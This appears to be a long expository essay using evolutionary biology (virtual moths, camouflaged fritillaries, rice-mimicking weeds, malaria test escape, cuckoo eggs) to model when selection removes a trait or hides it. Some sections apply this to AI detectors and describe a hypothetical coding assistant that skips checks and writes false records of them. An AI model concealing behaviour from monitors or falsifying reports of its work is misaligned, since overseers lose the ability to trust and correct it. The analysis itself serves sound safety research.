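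Pietrewicz and Kamil ran a cleaner test in the 1970s with captive blue jays, which eat camouflaged moths in the wild. The jays looked at slides of tree trunks, half of which had a moth on them, and got a piece of mealworm for pecking at a moth. In some blocks of 16 slides, all eight moths belonged to one species, and in others two species appeared in random order. The jays improved during the single-species blocks but not during the mixed ones. The reward was the same for both species, so a growing taste for one kind of moth could not explain the result.

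In a later experiment with moths drawn on a computer screen, Bond and Kamil found that a search image also has a drawback. After a run of one type of moth, jays more often missed another type if it was better hidden than the first.

Rare forms have an advantage because a jay that keeps finding the common form looks for more of the same and misses the others. The rare forms then multiply until one of them is common enough for the jay to learn. This is frequency dependence again, but here it comes from the predator's attention rather than from a weakened warning signal.

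The advantage of being rare has limits. In *Defeating Crypsis*, searchers kept improving at finding every type of target, with no sign that learning one made them worse at another. The targets may have been too easy, or their mixed order may have kept searchers from forming a search image. *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders* cites experiments with artificial prey in which birds ate disproportionately more of the rare form once prey were very dense.

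### The blue jays and the digital moths

In Bond and Kamil's 1998 experiment, the jays' hunting changed the prey population. The researchers began with 240 digital moths, 80 of each of three forms, on a speckled background, and six jays hunted them. The program removed every moth a jay detected and let the rest copy themselves back up to 240 for the next day, so each day was one generation. The population moved towards the same mix whatever the starting numbers of each form, with the best-hidden form the most common, and it returned to that mix after the researchers disturbed it.

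The researchers then introduced new forms of moth. The first spread until the jays learned to look for it, then declined until it was about as common as two of the original forms. The second was so well hidden that only two of the six jays had learned to detect it after 50 generations. It came to dominate the population, and the other forms survived only because the researchers restored each to at least five moths every generation. Search images therefore preserve variety only among forms that predators can learn to find.

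The researchers in that experiment had drawn all the forms themselves, but Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, let the moths evolve. Each moth had a genome of 117 bytes that set the position, shape and brightness of 18 overlapping wing patches, and the brightness and contrast of the whole wing. Each day, four jays searched for 200 moths, one display at a time, and half of the displays were empty. The program then bred 200 new moths to replace the old ones. It was 2.5 times as likely to breed from a moth that the jays had overlooked as from an average one they had found, and among those found it slightly favoured the ones that had taken longest to find. Offspring combined the genomes of two parents, with a few random mutations. The researchers ran the experiment three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations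 each time.

They compared these three lines with two sets of 200 control lines, which no jay ever saw. In one set, every moth had the same chance of breeding. In the other, they chose the parents with a formula based on how often, on average, the jays had found moths that were equally well hidden. The formula did not include whether a moth's pattern was common or rare.

In the jays' lines, crypticity, an index of how closely a moth's shades of grey matched the background's, rose from 0.47 to 0.60, averaged over the last five generations. Variety, the average difference between each moth and the most typical one, rose from 0.27 to 0.53. Both also rose somewhat in the controls, but in all three of the jays' lines the moths ended up better hidden than the unselected moths and more varied than the formula's moths. In two of those lines, they were also more varied than the unselected moths.

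The moths selected by the formula were the best hidden of all. A moderately hidden moth could survive the jays if it looked unusual, but looking unusual did not help it survive under the formula. Records of individual searches support this explanation. The more one of the best-hidden moths differed from the last moth the jays had found, the more likely they were to miss it. This difference had no effect for moths that were easier to find.

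The experiment had only three lines, and the same four birds hunted in all of them, becoming more accurate from one line to the next. In two lines, part of the variety came from mutations that spread abruptly and changed the brightness or contrast of the whole wing. Evolving prey outdoors has also proved harder. *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns* describes artificial prey whose breeding depended on attacks by wild birds. Their camouflage improved only weakly, and not consistently between runs. When people searched for similar targets on screens, some populations became more conspicuous.

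### What a trained detector leaves behind

A detector that learns from known cases of a harmful behaviour should be best at finding the kinds with the most examples. The cases it misses should then be more varied and less familiar than the ones it learned from. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of harmful output | Cases in the first 100 | Share the detector catches | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
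| A, many known examples | 60 | 95% | 3 |
| B | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| C | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| D, almost no known examples | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The detector catches 79 of the 100 cases. Kind A makes up most of the original cases but only a seventh of the missed ones. If developers build the next round of models from those that passed, and those models' harmful outputs have the same mix of kinds as the missed cases, the same detector will catch only 45 of the next 100.

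After a further round, kind D makes up 70 per cent of what gets through, so the variety does not last. A detector that never changes resembles Bond and Kamil's formula, because it gives an output the same score however common its kind has become. It should favour the outputs it detects worst, as with the moth that only two jays could find. A detector that developers keep retraining on newly caught outputs is more like the jays. It should leave a more varied set of cases, some of them not especially well hidden.

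Even then, the comparison with jays is loose. A jay that concentrates on one form gets worse at spotting others it already knows, which keeps several familiar forms in the population. A program can check every output for every known kind at once. A rare kind can escape such a detector only while examples of it are lacking, and only if it shares no telling feature with the known kinds. Human reviewers are more like jays because their attention is limited.

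The prediction of variety also assumes a population. Bond and Kamil's moths lived alongside one another, and the common ones drew the jays' attention away from the rest. A training run produces only one model, which may have a single way of passing the detector. There would then be one unfamiliar form to find, and any variety would be across separate runs or different developers' models.

A single model is in one respect easier to catch than a population of moths, because one flagged output can lead a developer to investigate the whole model, while finding one moth does nothing to the next. If a model produces only kind D, and the detector has a 10 per cent chance of catching each output independently, it has an 88 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 20. But one model's outputs are likely to resemble each other, so a detector that misses the first may miss all 20 for the same reason.

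## When selection removes a behaviour and when it hides it

Whether selection removes a behaviour or hides it depends on whether a hidden form arises, how well the test detects that form, and how much of a disadvantage hiding brings. A small mathematical model makes these conditions exact, but its figures are invented for illustration, and real populations don't meet all of its assumptions.

### Clean, open and concealed types

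Suppose a population contains three types. Clean types lack an unwanted behaviour, open types show it, and concealed types have it but give fewer signs of it. Every generation, a test examines each member, and any member it catches leaves no copies. A type's fitness is the average number of copies each member leaves in the next generation. Clean types have a fitness of exactly one.

The behaviour brings a benefit $b$, so an open type would leave $1+b$ copies without a test. Hiding the behaviour lowers this by $k$, so a concealed type would leave $1+b-k$. The test catches a share $d$ of open types and a share $c$ of concealed ones.

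| Type | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Clean | $1$ |
| Open | $(1+b)(1-d)$ |
| Concealed | $(1+b-k)(1-c)$ |

Skipping tedious checks, for example, may benefit a coding assistant by helping it finish more tasks and attract more users. If the assistant also has to write a false record of the checks, the time this takes is a disadvantage of hiding the behaviour.

Concealed types spread at the expense of clean ones when their fitness is above 1, which means when

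$$c < \frac{b-k}{1+b-k}.$$

With $b=0.3$ and $k=0.05$, the limit is $0.25/1.25$, or 0.2. Concealment spreads if the test catches fewer than one concealed type in five, and dies out if it catches more. Language models trained against a lie detector likewise became honest only when the detector caught a large enough share of their lies. The limit for open types is $b/(1+b)$, about 0.23 here. If the test catches a smaller share of them, even the open behaviour persists.

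Now suppose the test catches 70 per cent of open types and 10 per cent of concealed ones. Open types have a fitness of 0.39, so an initial 1,000 falls, on average, to fewer than one after eight generations. Concealed types have a fitness of 1.125, so a single one grows, on average, to more than 1,000 in 60 generations. Catching 99 per cent of open types would not prevent this growth, because the fitness of concealed types does not depend on $d$. A developer can measure $d$ using known cases, but cannot measure $c$ this way because it concerns cases that nobody has recognised yet.

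The limit rises with the value of the behaviour. If $b$ were 1, the test would have to catch 49 per cent of concealed types. If hiding lowered fitness by as much as the behaviour raised it, catching any share of them, however small, would be enough. False alarms help concealed types because they reduce the number of clean ones. If the test wrongly discards 10 per cent of clean types, lowering their fitness to 0.9, the limit for concealment rises from 20 to 28 per cent.

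### The supply of hidden variants

A concealed type can spread only once it exists. If each comes from a chance change in an open type, the number of chances depends on how many open types there are before the test has removed them all. Let $n$ be the number at the start and $W$ their fitness, which is below 1 if the test is working. The next generation has $nW$ open types, the one after has $nW^2$, and the total over all generations is

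$$n + nW + nW^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-W}.$$

The table uses $n=1{,}000$ and $b=0.3$, and assumes that one open type in 10,000 gives rise to a concealed variant.

| Share of open types caught | $W$ | Open types that ever exist | Expected concealed variants | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.975 | 40,000 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 30% | 0.91 | 11,100 | 1.1 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 2,860 | 0.29 | 25% |
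| 70% | 0.39 | 1,640 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 1,150 | 0.11 | 11% |

A strict test does not change the rewards of concealment, but it removes the open types before they have produced many variants. The test in the table that allows the most concealed variants is the one only just strong enough to make the open types decline, because they persist longest under it. The starting number of open types also matters. With 10,000 at the start, the test that catches 70 per cent would allow 1.6 concealed variants, more than the 30 per cent test allows when there are 1,000 at the start.

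Biologists use the same calculation to study evolutionary rescue, in which a population heading for extinction adapts in time to survive. Conservationists hope for this outcome, while a developer trying to remove a behaviour hopes to prevent it. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) models a population that shrinks by a share $r$ each generation after a sudden change in its surroundings. The number of helpful mutants that arise before the population dies out is its starting size times the mutation rate, divided by $r$, which is the table's formula with $r = 1-W$.

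Most new variants also disappear by chance while they are still rare. For a variant whose fitness is slightly above 1, Orr and Unckless put the chance of surviving this stage at about twice the amount by which its fitness exceeds 1, and they give a correction for larger values. With that correction, a concealed type with a fitness of 1.125 has a little over a one in five chance of surviving. The probability that concealment becomes established is then about 4 per cent under the 70 per cent test and a little over 20 per cent under the 30 per cent test.

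These figures assume that few concealed variants existed before testing began. If open types have been copying themselves for a long time, mutation keeps producing concealed ones, but they remain rare because hiding has a disadvantage and, before testing, no benefit. Orr and Unckless use the standard result that such a variant settles at a frequency equal to the mutation rate divided by its disadvantage. Here that comes to about 2.6 concealed types per 1,000. Stricter selection against open types does not remove these, and the chance that at least one of them founds a lasting line is above 40 per cent. A behaviour that is new when testing starts should therefore be easier to eliminate than one that has had time to diversify.

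A larger population usually has more variants of both kinds. *Surviving environmental change* describes an exception, in which a larger population is more likely to go extinct. In its model, the variant that could save the population reduces fitness before the environment changes, and selection removes such variants more reliably from larger populations.

### Fritillaries under harvest

Several organisms have lived under human or animal inspection for long enough to test these ideas. Most of them cannot give up what the inspector wants. A plant dug up for its bulb cannot live without a bulb, so there is no clean type, and the population has to hide or shrink. In the formula, $b$ is then very large and the limit on $c$ is close to 1. These cases are therefore a poor test of the limit itself, but they can show whether the strength of inspection, the supply of variants and the fitness lost by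 hiding matter.

*Fritillaria delavayi* is a small herb that grows on bare scree in the mountains of south-western China. People have used its bulbs in medicine for over 2,000 years. It takes more than 3,500 plants to produce a kilogram of dried bulbs, which sells for about 480 US dollars. In some places the leaves are bright green and easy to spot, while in others they are grey or brown like the surrounding rock.

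Niu, Stevens and Sun, in *Commercial harvesting has driven the evolution of camouflage in an alpine plant*, measured the colours of leaves and rocks in eight populations and calculated how different they look to human eyes. They estimated harvesting by dividing the amount village herb dealers recorded from 2014 to 2019 by the number of plants growing nearby. They also timed how long it took to dig down to a bulb. The leaves matched the rocks more closely where people harvested more heavily, with a correlation of −0.84 between harvesting and the colour difference. They matched less closely where digging was slow, with a correlation of 0.68 between digging time and the colour difference. One population was easy to dig but still green, and few people collected there, according to the dealers' records.

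We would expect this pattern if open types survive wherever the inspector catches few of them. The correlation with harvesting is weaker than it looks, though. It uses nearly 140 plants, but the researchers had dealers' records for only seven populations, so it compares just seven places, which may differ in other ways. It also uses six years of records to represent a much longer history of harvesting.

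Grazing animals are the obvious alternative explanation for the colour change. Niu and colleagues found few bite marks and saw no animal eating the plant, which contains alkaloids that deter rodents. They accept, however, that they have not ruled out grazers. In an online game, 542 players took longer to find plants that stood out less. Colour can therefore affect whether a person finds a fritillary, though the game cannot show that people caused the change.

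Hiding might have reduced the plant's pollination, since the flowers in camouflaged populations also match the rock. *Pollinator shift ensures reproductive success in a camouflaged alpine plant* concluded that a change of pollinator had offset this problem. The disadvantage of hiding can therefore shrink after hiding has begun.

### A weed in the rice fields

Some barnyard grass came to look like rice under hand weeding, and these plants carry genetic evidence of selection. The usual form, *Echinochloa crus-galli*, sprawls. According to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), plants on dry farmland have loose leaves, bent stem joints and red or purple stem bases. Those in rice paddies grow upright and have green bases, like rice, and the resemblance is closest in seedlings.

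Wet ground alone could make a plant grow differently, so the researchers had to show that the grass inherits its shape. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* describes how they grew over 800 samples three times each in one experimental paddy, then repeated the work the next year with about 250. In *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2019) then compared the genomes of plants that looked like rice and plants that did not. (The mimicry is named after Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet botanist who proposed that weeds evolve to resemble crops.) They found signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes that probably influence a plant's shape, including *LAZY1*, which controls how widely the side shoots spread.

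The lookalikes separated from the others about 1,000 years ago. Zhejiang University connects this with the Song dynasty, when the population and rice farming grew quickly in the Yangtze basin. The connection is plausible, but it rests only on the dates coinciding. The lookalikes also have less genetic variety, which means they descend from a small number of plants. Rescue would have this effect, because a rescued population shrinks before it recovers, but the same thing would happen if a few seeds reached the paddies first by chance.

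The weed is still harmful because it competes with the rice, and Zhejiang University calls it the most hazardous weed of all. McElroy points out that an animal or a machine could do the weeding instead of a person.

It is still unclear what happens when inspection ends. In the three-type model, open types would return if hiding reduced reproduction at all, because they would leave more copies once testing stopped. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* asks whether barnyard grass is now losing its mimicry, since herbicides act on it regardless of its appearance, and whether mimicry reduces its reproduction at all. Niu and colleagues would like to see a similar experiment with fritillaries in places where harvesting has eased.

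### Malaria parasites that were half hidden already

The malaria parasites that escape the rapid test show why existing variants matter. Most versions of the test react to both the protein HRP2 and a similar protein, HRP3. A parasite that has lost only the gene for HRP2 may therefore still test positive, so parasites escape the test reliably only when they have lost both genes.

*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* examined the HRP2 and HRP3 genes in 610 infections. Parasites lacked only HRP3 in 31 per cent, only HRP2 in 4 per cent, and both in 22 per cent. The researchers deliberately included many infections that the test had missed, so these percentages don't represent all infections in Ethiopia.

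The DNA around the missing genes indicates that parasites began losing HRP3 before HRP2. When a mutation spreads quickly, the DNA on either side spreads with it, and later generations gradually break up the combination. The DNA around the missing HRP2 gene was nearly identical along the whole stretch that researchers examined, which indicates that this loss spread recently. The DNA around the missing HRP3 gene varied much more, which suggests older losses that happened several times. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* supports this order, since HRP3 losses were already common in samples from that year. When clinics began to treat only people who tested positive, many parasites needed one more mutation, the loss of HRP2, to escape detection.

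Testing may not be the only cause. Parasites without these genes are also common in South America, where treatment has never depended much on rapid tests. Losing the genes might make the illness milder, so fewer people seek treatment, or the parasites may have lost them along with neighbouring genes that selection was acting on. Within Ethiopia, the estimated share of infections missed because of HRP2 loss ranged from 1.1 per cent in Gambella to 14.9 per cent in Tigray under the same national policy. Testing explains the recent spread of HRP2 loss better than it explains why HRP3 loss was already common.

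Where such parasites dominate, the test misses most *falciparum* infections. *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* describes 148 patients with suspected malaria in Mizan Aman, Ethiopia. DNA analysis found *falciparum* infections in 29 of them. The rapid test missed 26 of these infections, and the parasites lacked both genes in 27. The sample is small, and low parasite counts may explain some of the misses.

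### Crickets that stopped singing

Male field crickets, *Teleogryllus oceanicus*, sing to attract females. In Hawaii the song also attracts a fly, *Ormia ochracea*, whose larvae eat the cricket from the inside. According to The Scientist's *For Some Male Crickets, Silence Means Survival*, cricket numbers on the island of Kauai crashed in 1991 and had recovered twelve years later. By then, most males were silent because a mutation had changed their wings. This looks like evolutionary rescue in the wild, although the recovery might also have had other causes.

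Zuk, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *Sexual Signal Loss*, estimate that the mutation took about 20 generations, or five years, to spread on Kauai. Between 2005 and 2012 they surveyed three islands, collecting every cricket they found within two metres of a chosen point. They then played recorded song from that point for 20 minutes and counted the crickets that came.

All the males researchers caught in their Kauai plots were silent, although the researchers could usually hear a few others singing nearby. On Oahu, about half were silent. On the Big Island, they found no silent males until August 2010, and such males remained rare. The fly lives on all three islands, so its presence alone doesn't determine how common silence becomes. The supply of silencing mutations may be part of the reason, since those on Kauai and Oahu seem to have arisen separately. The islands could also differ in how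 much silence reduces a male's chances of reproducing.

*Sexual signal loss in field crickets maintained despite strong sexual selection* (2019) reports that sexual selection still strongly favours males that sing. Silent males find mates by settling near a singer and intercepting females on their way to him. Males with normal wings sometimes do this too, so the silent mutants didn't need to evolve a new behaviour. Zuk and colleagues also found that crickets from quieter populations approached recorded song more readily, which makes silent males more likely to meet females near a singer.

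The three-type model assumes that the disadvantage of hiding stays the same however many individuals hide, which isn't true of the crickets. A silent male depends on singing males, so each additional silent male makes silence work less well for the others. Silence still spread to nearly all the males on Kauai, although one would expect this dependence to slow it.

Whether this counts as elimination or concealment depends on how the behaviour is defined. Singing has almost disappeared from Kauai, but the crickets still mate, which was the purpose of singing, in a way that the fly cannot track. Similarly, if a developer penalises one way of reaching a goal, an AI system could stop using it and reach the goal another way. The crickets may also be finding a new way to signal. *Responses of intended and unintended receivers to a novel sexual signal* studied a more recent sound from another Hawaiian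 population, and the responses of crickets and flies suggest that males can use it to reach females with less risk of alerting the fly.

### Signs that cannot be separated from the behaviour

In all these cases, the sign could change while the trait it revealed stayed. A fritillary's leaf colour has little to do with its bulb, and a malaria parasite can infect people without HRP2. Selection is more likely to remove a behaviour when the behaviour itself produces the sign. Variants that keep the behaviour but lose the sign may then be very rare, or losing the sign may take away so much of the benefit that $k$ is close to $b$. Partly hidden variants may also show enough of the sign for the test to catch them. In the extreme case, the sign is itself the trait that selection removes, as with the dark wings of peppered moths.

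One of the two tests in the Ethiopian survey also detected a sign of this more dependable kind, the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The parasite uses it to get energy from sugar, so it would be much harder to lose than HRP2. But *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* notes that tests relying on this enzyme have performed poorly, whereas HRP2 is abundant in the blood and easy to detect. The sign that is hardest to lose may be a weak one, and a developer who chooses it then gives up some detection now for a test that lasts longer.

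The disease SARS shows how far a dependable sign can go. It spread to almost 30 countries in 2003, and health authorities stopped it without a vaccine, by isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their contacts. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when this can succeed. Let $R_0$ be the number of people whom one case infects if nobody intervenes, and let $\theta$ be the share of those infections that happen before symptoms appear or without any. If the authorities isolate a share $\varepsilon$ of cases as soon as they have symptoms, each case infects on average

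$$R_0\,\bigl(1-\varepsilon(1-\theta)\bigr)$$

others, and the outbreak dies out when this is below 1. With perfect isolation the condition is simply $\theta < 1/R_0$.

In effect, $\theta$ measures how much of the behaviour, infecting others, happens without the sign. Fraser and colleagues estimated that $\theta$ was below 11 per cent for SARS, because patients were most infectious several days after falling ill. With $R_0$ at 3 and 90 per cent of cases isolated, each case would have infected about 0.6 others. For pandemic influenza they put $\theta$ at 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, with the same $R_0$ and isolation, each case would infect about 1.4 others, and the outbreak would grow. For smallpox they put $\theta$ under 20 per cent if the rash counted as the first symptom.

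A dependable sign helps little if nobody acts on it quickly. Any delay between falling ill and going into isolation adds to $\theta$, because the patient keeps infecting people. In Hong Kong the delays were long at first but shortened after public announcements urged people to report early.

A SARS strain that spread before causing symptoms would have been the concealed type, but it had few chances to arise. *Clinical and epidemiological predictors of transmission in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* gives a total of 8,098 reported cases. We can't know whether a longer outbreak would have produced such a strain, but coronaviruses can spread this way, as people with COVID-19 often infect others before they feel ill. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that this difference in timing may explain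 why SARS was far easier to control. Symptoms were a dependable sign of SARS during the outbreak, but they might not have remained one. Only the human outbreak ended, and related viruses may survive in animals.

### Rye, the weed that became a crop

A population under inspection can also develop the traits the inspector wants. Vavilov thought this had happened to rye and oats. *Genomics Reveals How Humans Can Inadvertently Drive Plant Mimicry* (Williams, 2020) summarises his idea that both began as weeds in wheat fields, where the plants that looked most like wheat escaped weeding. After many generations, farmers grew rye and oats as crops in their own right.

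Vavilov had seen the stages side by side in Afghanistan and Soviet Central Asia. At low altitudes, rye was a weed among the wheat. Higher up, it competed strongly with the wheat, and where it was too high for wheat to grow, farmers planted only rye. This rye kept its grains on the ear until harvest, whereas a wild plant drops them.

Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025), in *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, traced how rye grains from archaeological sites across Europe changed over time. Rye arrived there as a weed more than 6,000 years ago. Its grains widened only during the first millennium BC, by 29 per cent on average. It probably became a crop between 2,500 and 2,000 years ago, after at least 3,500 years as a weed in European fields.

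Once the change began, it happened two to six times as fast as the corresponding change in wheat and barley. Fuller and colleagues take this as a sign that farmers were by then deliberately choosing the better plants. These farmers were experienced and needed a cereal for cold or poor land, where rye does well. In the three-type model, looking like wheat had helped rye avoid the test, but rye became a crop because farmers stopped selecting against it and began selecting for its grain.

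*Sequencing of historical plastid genomes reveal exceptional genetic diversity* calls the evolution of rye much disputed but finds ample evidence that the crop descends from weedy rather than wild rye. We would expect the same ancestry if rye had never looked much like wheat and had simply outgrown it on poor land. Neither the genetic evidence nor the width of the grains shows that weeding made rye resemble wheat, so that claim still rests mainly on Vavilov's reasoning.

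## Arms races between mimics and the animals they deceive

In the three-type model, the test catches the same share of each type in every generation, but real receivers change. Blue jays learn to find a new form of moth, and over many generations a receiver's senses and habits can evolve. Two species coevolve when each evolves in response to the other. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, compared this to an arms race, in which an adaptation on one side changes the selection on the other and leads to a counter-adaptation. One of their examples is brood parasites, such as the common cuckoo, which lay their eggs in the nests of other species and leave these hosts to raise the young. Hosts evolve to throw out eggs that look different from their own, which favours parasites whose eggs match the host's more closely.

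Such a race can go several ways. Both sides may improve until further improvement would do them more harm than good. Common forms may lose their advantage and later regain it, so the two species cycle. Mimics and the animals they copy may settle into a stable mixture. Or the receiver may stop discriminating, because the mistakes it makes when discriminating harm it more than the deception does.

### Running for life or for dinner

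Dawkins and Krebs argued that a species under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection, and called this the life-dinner principle. Wadhawan's *evolutionary arms races and life* (2013) quotes Dawkins's example of a rabbit that runs faster than a fox because the fox is "only running for his dinner". A slow rabbit dies, while a slow fox goes hungry and tries again. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* applies the idea to parasites. A parasite that fails against its host usually dies, whereas a host that fails usually just has fewer offspring.

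Selection can act more strongly on cuckoos than on their hosts, even though a bird that raises a cuckoo may lose its whole brood. This is because every cuckoo egg has to get past a host, while most hosts never meet a cuckoo. Suppose cuckoos lay in 5 per cent of a host's nests, and every host that raises a cuckoo loses its brood. Hosts that accept every egg keep 95 per cent of their broods. Hosts that reject half the cuckoo eggs keep 97.5 per cent, an improvement of under 3 per cent. But a cuckoo whose eggs are accepted 75 per cent of the time, instead of 50, has 50 per cent more eggs accepted.

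Strong selection still needs variants to act on, and it may have to act in several arms races at once. Wadhawan points out that a predator with many kinds of prey is in a race with each of them, while a predator that hunts only one kind is more likely to match that prey's improvements.

### When a host should accept a strange egg

A host with a strict standard removes more parasitic eggs, but also more of its own. In 1989 the biologist Hudson Kern Reeve set out a general theory of such acceptance thresholds. As with the bird and the wasp, the best threshold depends on how often each case occurs and how much harm each mistake does.

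An invented example shows how a host can do best by accepting everything. The host lays four eggs. A parasite replaces one with its own, and the parasitic chick kills the other three young. A host that discriminates rejects half of the parasitic eggs, but in a fifth of the nests without a parasite it throws out one of its own. If $q$ is the share of nests with a parasitic egg, discriminating pays when

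$$3 \times 0.5 \times q > 0.2 \times (1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above about 12 per cent. (This leaves out mistakes in nests that do contain a parasite.) Now suppose the parasite's eggs improve until the host rejects only a fifth of them and makes as many mistakes as before. The limit rises to 25 per cent. If a fifth of nests contain a parasitic egg, the host should now stop rejecting eggs, although it will lose a fifth of its broods. Once it stops, the parasite's eggs are no longer under selection to improve.

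Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik applied this reasoning to reed warblers in 1996. They concluded that whether a warbler should reject a well-matched cuckoo egg depends on its recognition errors and on the probability that a cuckoo has visited.

Some hosts reject eggs more readily when the danger of parasitism seems higher. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* describes an experiment on the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler parasitised by the cuckoo finch. Researchers put a foreign egg in each nest and a dummy bird nearby. Prinias rejected the egg in 58 per cent of nests after seeing a dummy female cuckoo finch, and in 39 per cent after seeing a dummy male bishop, a harmless bird. After seeing a dummy female bishop, which looks like a female cuckoo finch, they rejected it in 62.5 per cent. Each group had fewer than 20 pairs, so these percentages are rough.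 They suggest that prinias become stricter when they see a likely parasite, and that a harmless lookalike can trigger the same response.

### Eggs that are hard to forge

Prinia eggs also vary from one female to another, which makes them harder for the parasite to mimic. They may be white, blue, red or olive, with many kinds of markings, but each female lays one type all her life, which biologists call her egg signature. According to the University of Cambridge, the zoologist Claire Spottiswoode compares the eggs to bank notes, whose complicated markings make them hard to forge.

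To find out what prinias look for, Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens moved eggs between prinia nests in Zambia, in a study published in 2010. The birds rejected 63 eggs and accepted 62 (Spottiswoode and Stevens 2011, *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*). Differences in colour and in three features of the markings predicted rejection. Prinias relied on the features that most consistently separated real cuckoo finch eggs from their own. Together, colour and markings explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the birds' decisions, so much of what prinias respond to remains unknown.

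Information theory gives a measure of how hard a signature is to forge. If a population has $n$ equally common patterns, a signature carries $\log_2 n$ bits, and a forger who picks a pattern at random has a 1 in $n$ chance of matching a given nest. Four features with two equally common versions each, such as blue or white and spotted or plain, give $2^4 = 16$ patterns, or 4 bits, if they vary independently. If some features always occur together, the signature carries less information, even though each feature varies as much as before.

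| Four features with two versions each | Patterns | Bits | Random forger's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 16 | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| Two always occur together | 8 | 3 | 1 in 8 |
| All four always occur together | 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

The patterns also have to be about equally common. If half of all females laid eggs with the same pattern, a parasite that specialised in it would succeed half the time, however many other patterns existed. The cuckoo finch seems to choose nests at random rather than looking for eggs that match its own.

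Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, tested whether parasites drive this variety. They measured nine features of colour, brightness and pattern in the eggs of 22 African species, 12 of them current hosts of cuckoo finches or diederik cuckoos. The hosts' eggs were 1.04 higher on the study's scale of entropy, a measure of unpredictability that rises when features vary more or are less correlated. Caves and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to weaker correlations, because hosts' eggs had these under every definition of a host they tried. But greater variation had a larger, though less certain, estimated contribution (0.63, compared with 0.40 for weaker correlations), so both probably matter.

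A signature helps only if a female's own eggs look alike. Dixit (2023), in *Repeatable randomness invariant properties and the design of biological signatures*, found that the more distinctive egg patterns in prinias tend to be less consistent.

### Strict judges and varied eggs

A host can defend itself against parasitic eggs by inspecting eggs more closely or by laying more varied ones, and success at one weakens selection for the other. Spottiswoode and Stevens compared prinias with the red-faced cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch. On a scale that combined ten measurements, two prinia eggs differed by 0.65 on average and two cisticola eggs by 0.38. Cisticolas rejected eggs that differed from their own by as little as 0.28, compared with 0.47 for prinias. In simulations with real parasitic eggs, the two hosts did about equally well, with prinias rejecting 49 per cent and cisticolas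 52 per cent.

A third species, the rattling cisticola, was intermediate in both respects. None of the researchers' 211 breeding records of it from the area included a cuckoo finch egg. They think it is a former host that won the arms race, since it still rejects foreign eggs and cuckoo finches use it as a host elsewhere in Africa.

Zitting cisticolas make fewer errors than other hosts in telling their own eggs from foreign ones because their eggs fall into distinct categories. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, describe six categories, based on whether the egg is blue or white and whether its markings are large or small and dark or pale. There are six rather than eight because no egg has large dark markings. In the experiments, the birds rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs from a different category and accepted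 35 of 38 foreign eggs from the same category as their own. They threw out one of their own eggs in only one of the 90 trials.

With six equally common egg categories, a cuckoo finch laying in nests at random should succeed one time in six, or 16.7 per cent of the time. From the birds' choices and the appearance of real cuckoo finch eggs, Dixit and colleagues estimate that zitting cisticolas accept 15.2 per cent of them. By the same method, prinias, whose eggs vary continuously, accept 34.7 per cent, a better result than in the earlier simulation. Distinct categories weaken the usual trade-off. Because few eggs fall between them, a host can tolerate small differences among its own eggs without accepting many more of the parasite's. The study compared only four species, so something else about zitting cisticolas could explain their success.

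Distinct categories of egg may not last, even if they help the whole host population. If parasites copy the existing categories, a female that lays an intermediate egg is safer than her neighbours, and her descendants may fill the gaps between them.

### A nearly perfect forgery

When eggs vary from one bird to another, hosts can detect even an excellent mimic. The African cuckoo lays in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo, and its eggs are so similar to the drongo's that researchers sometimes overlooked one until it hatched. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a statistical classifier to separate the two species' eggs by colour and pattern. It was right about two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. They then swapped eggs between drongo nests in 114 trials and used the results to predict how drongos would treat real cuckoo eggs. The predicted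 rejection rate was 93.7 per cent, but it would be 35.9 per cent if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg.

The drongos' task is easier than the classifier's because a drongo compares a strange egg with its own eggs, not with drongo eggs in general. The overall difference in pattern predicted rejection best, so the feature that revealed the cuckoo egg may have varied from nest to nest. The sample was only 28 cuckoo eggs, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap between the two predictions is large.

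A receiver can catch nearly every mimic without eliminating them. Lund and colleagues calculate that a female cuckoo laying 20 eggs a year would raise one chick every four years, yet the species is still fairly common. Females may live long enough to make up for their failures, or cuckoos may be arriving from places where drongos are easier to fool.

### Escalation or cycles

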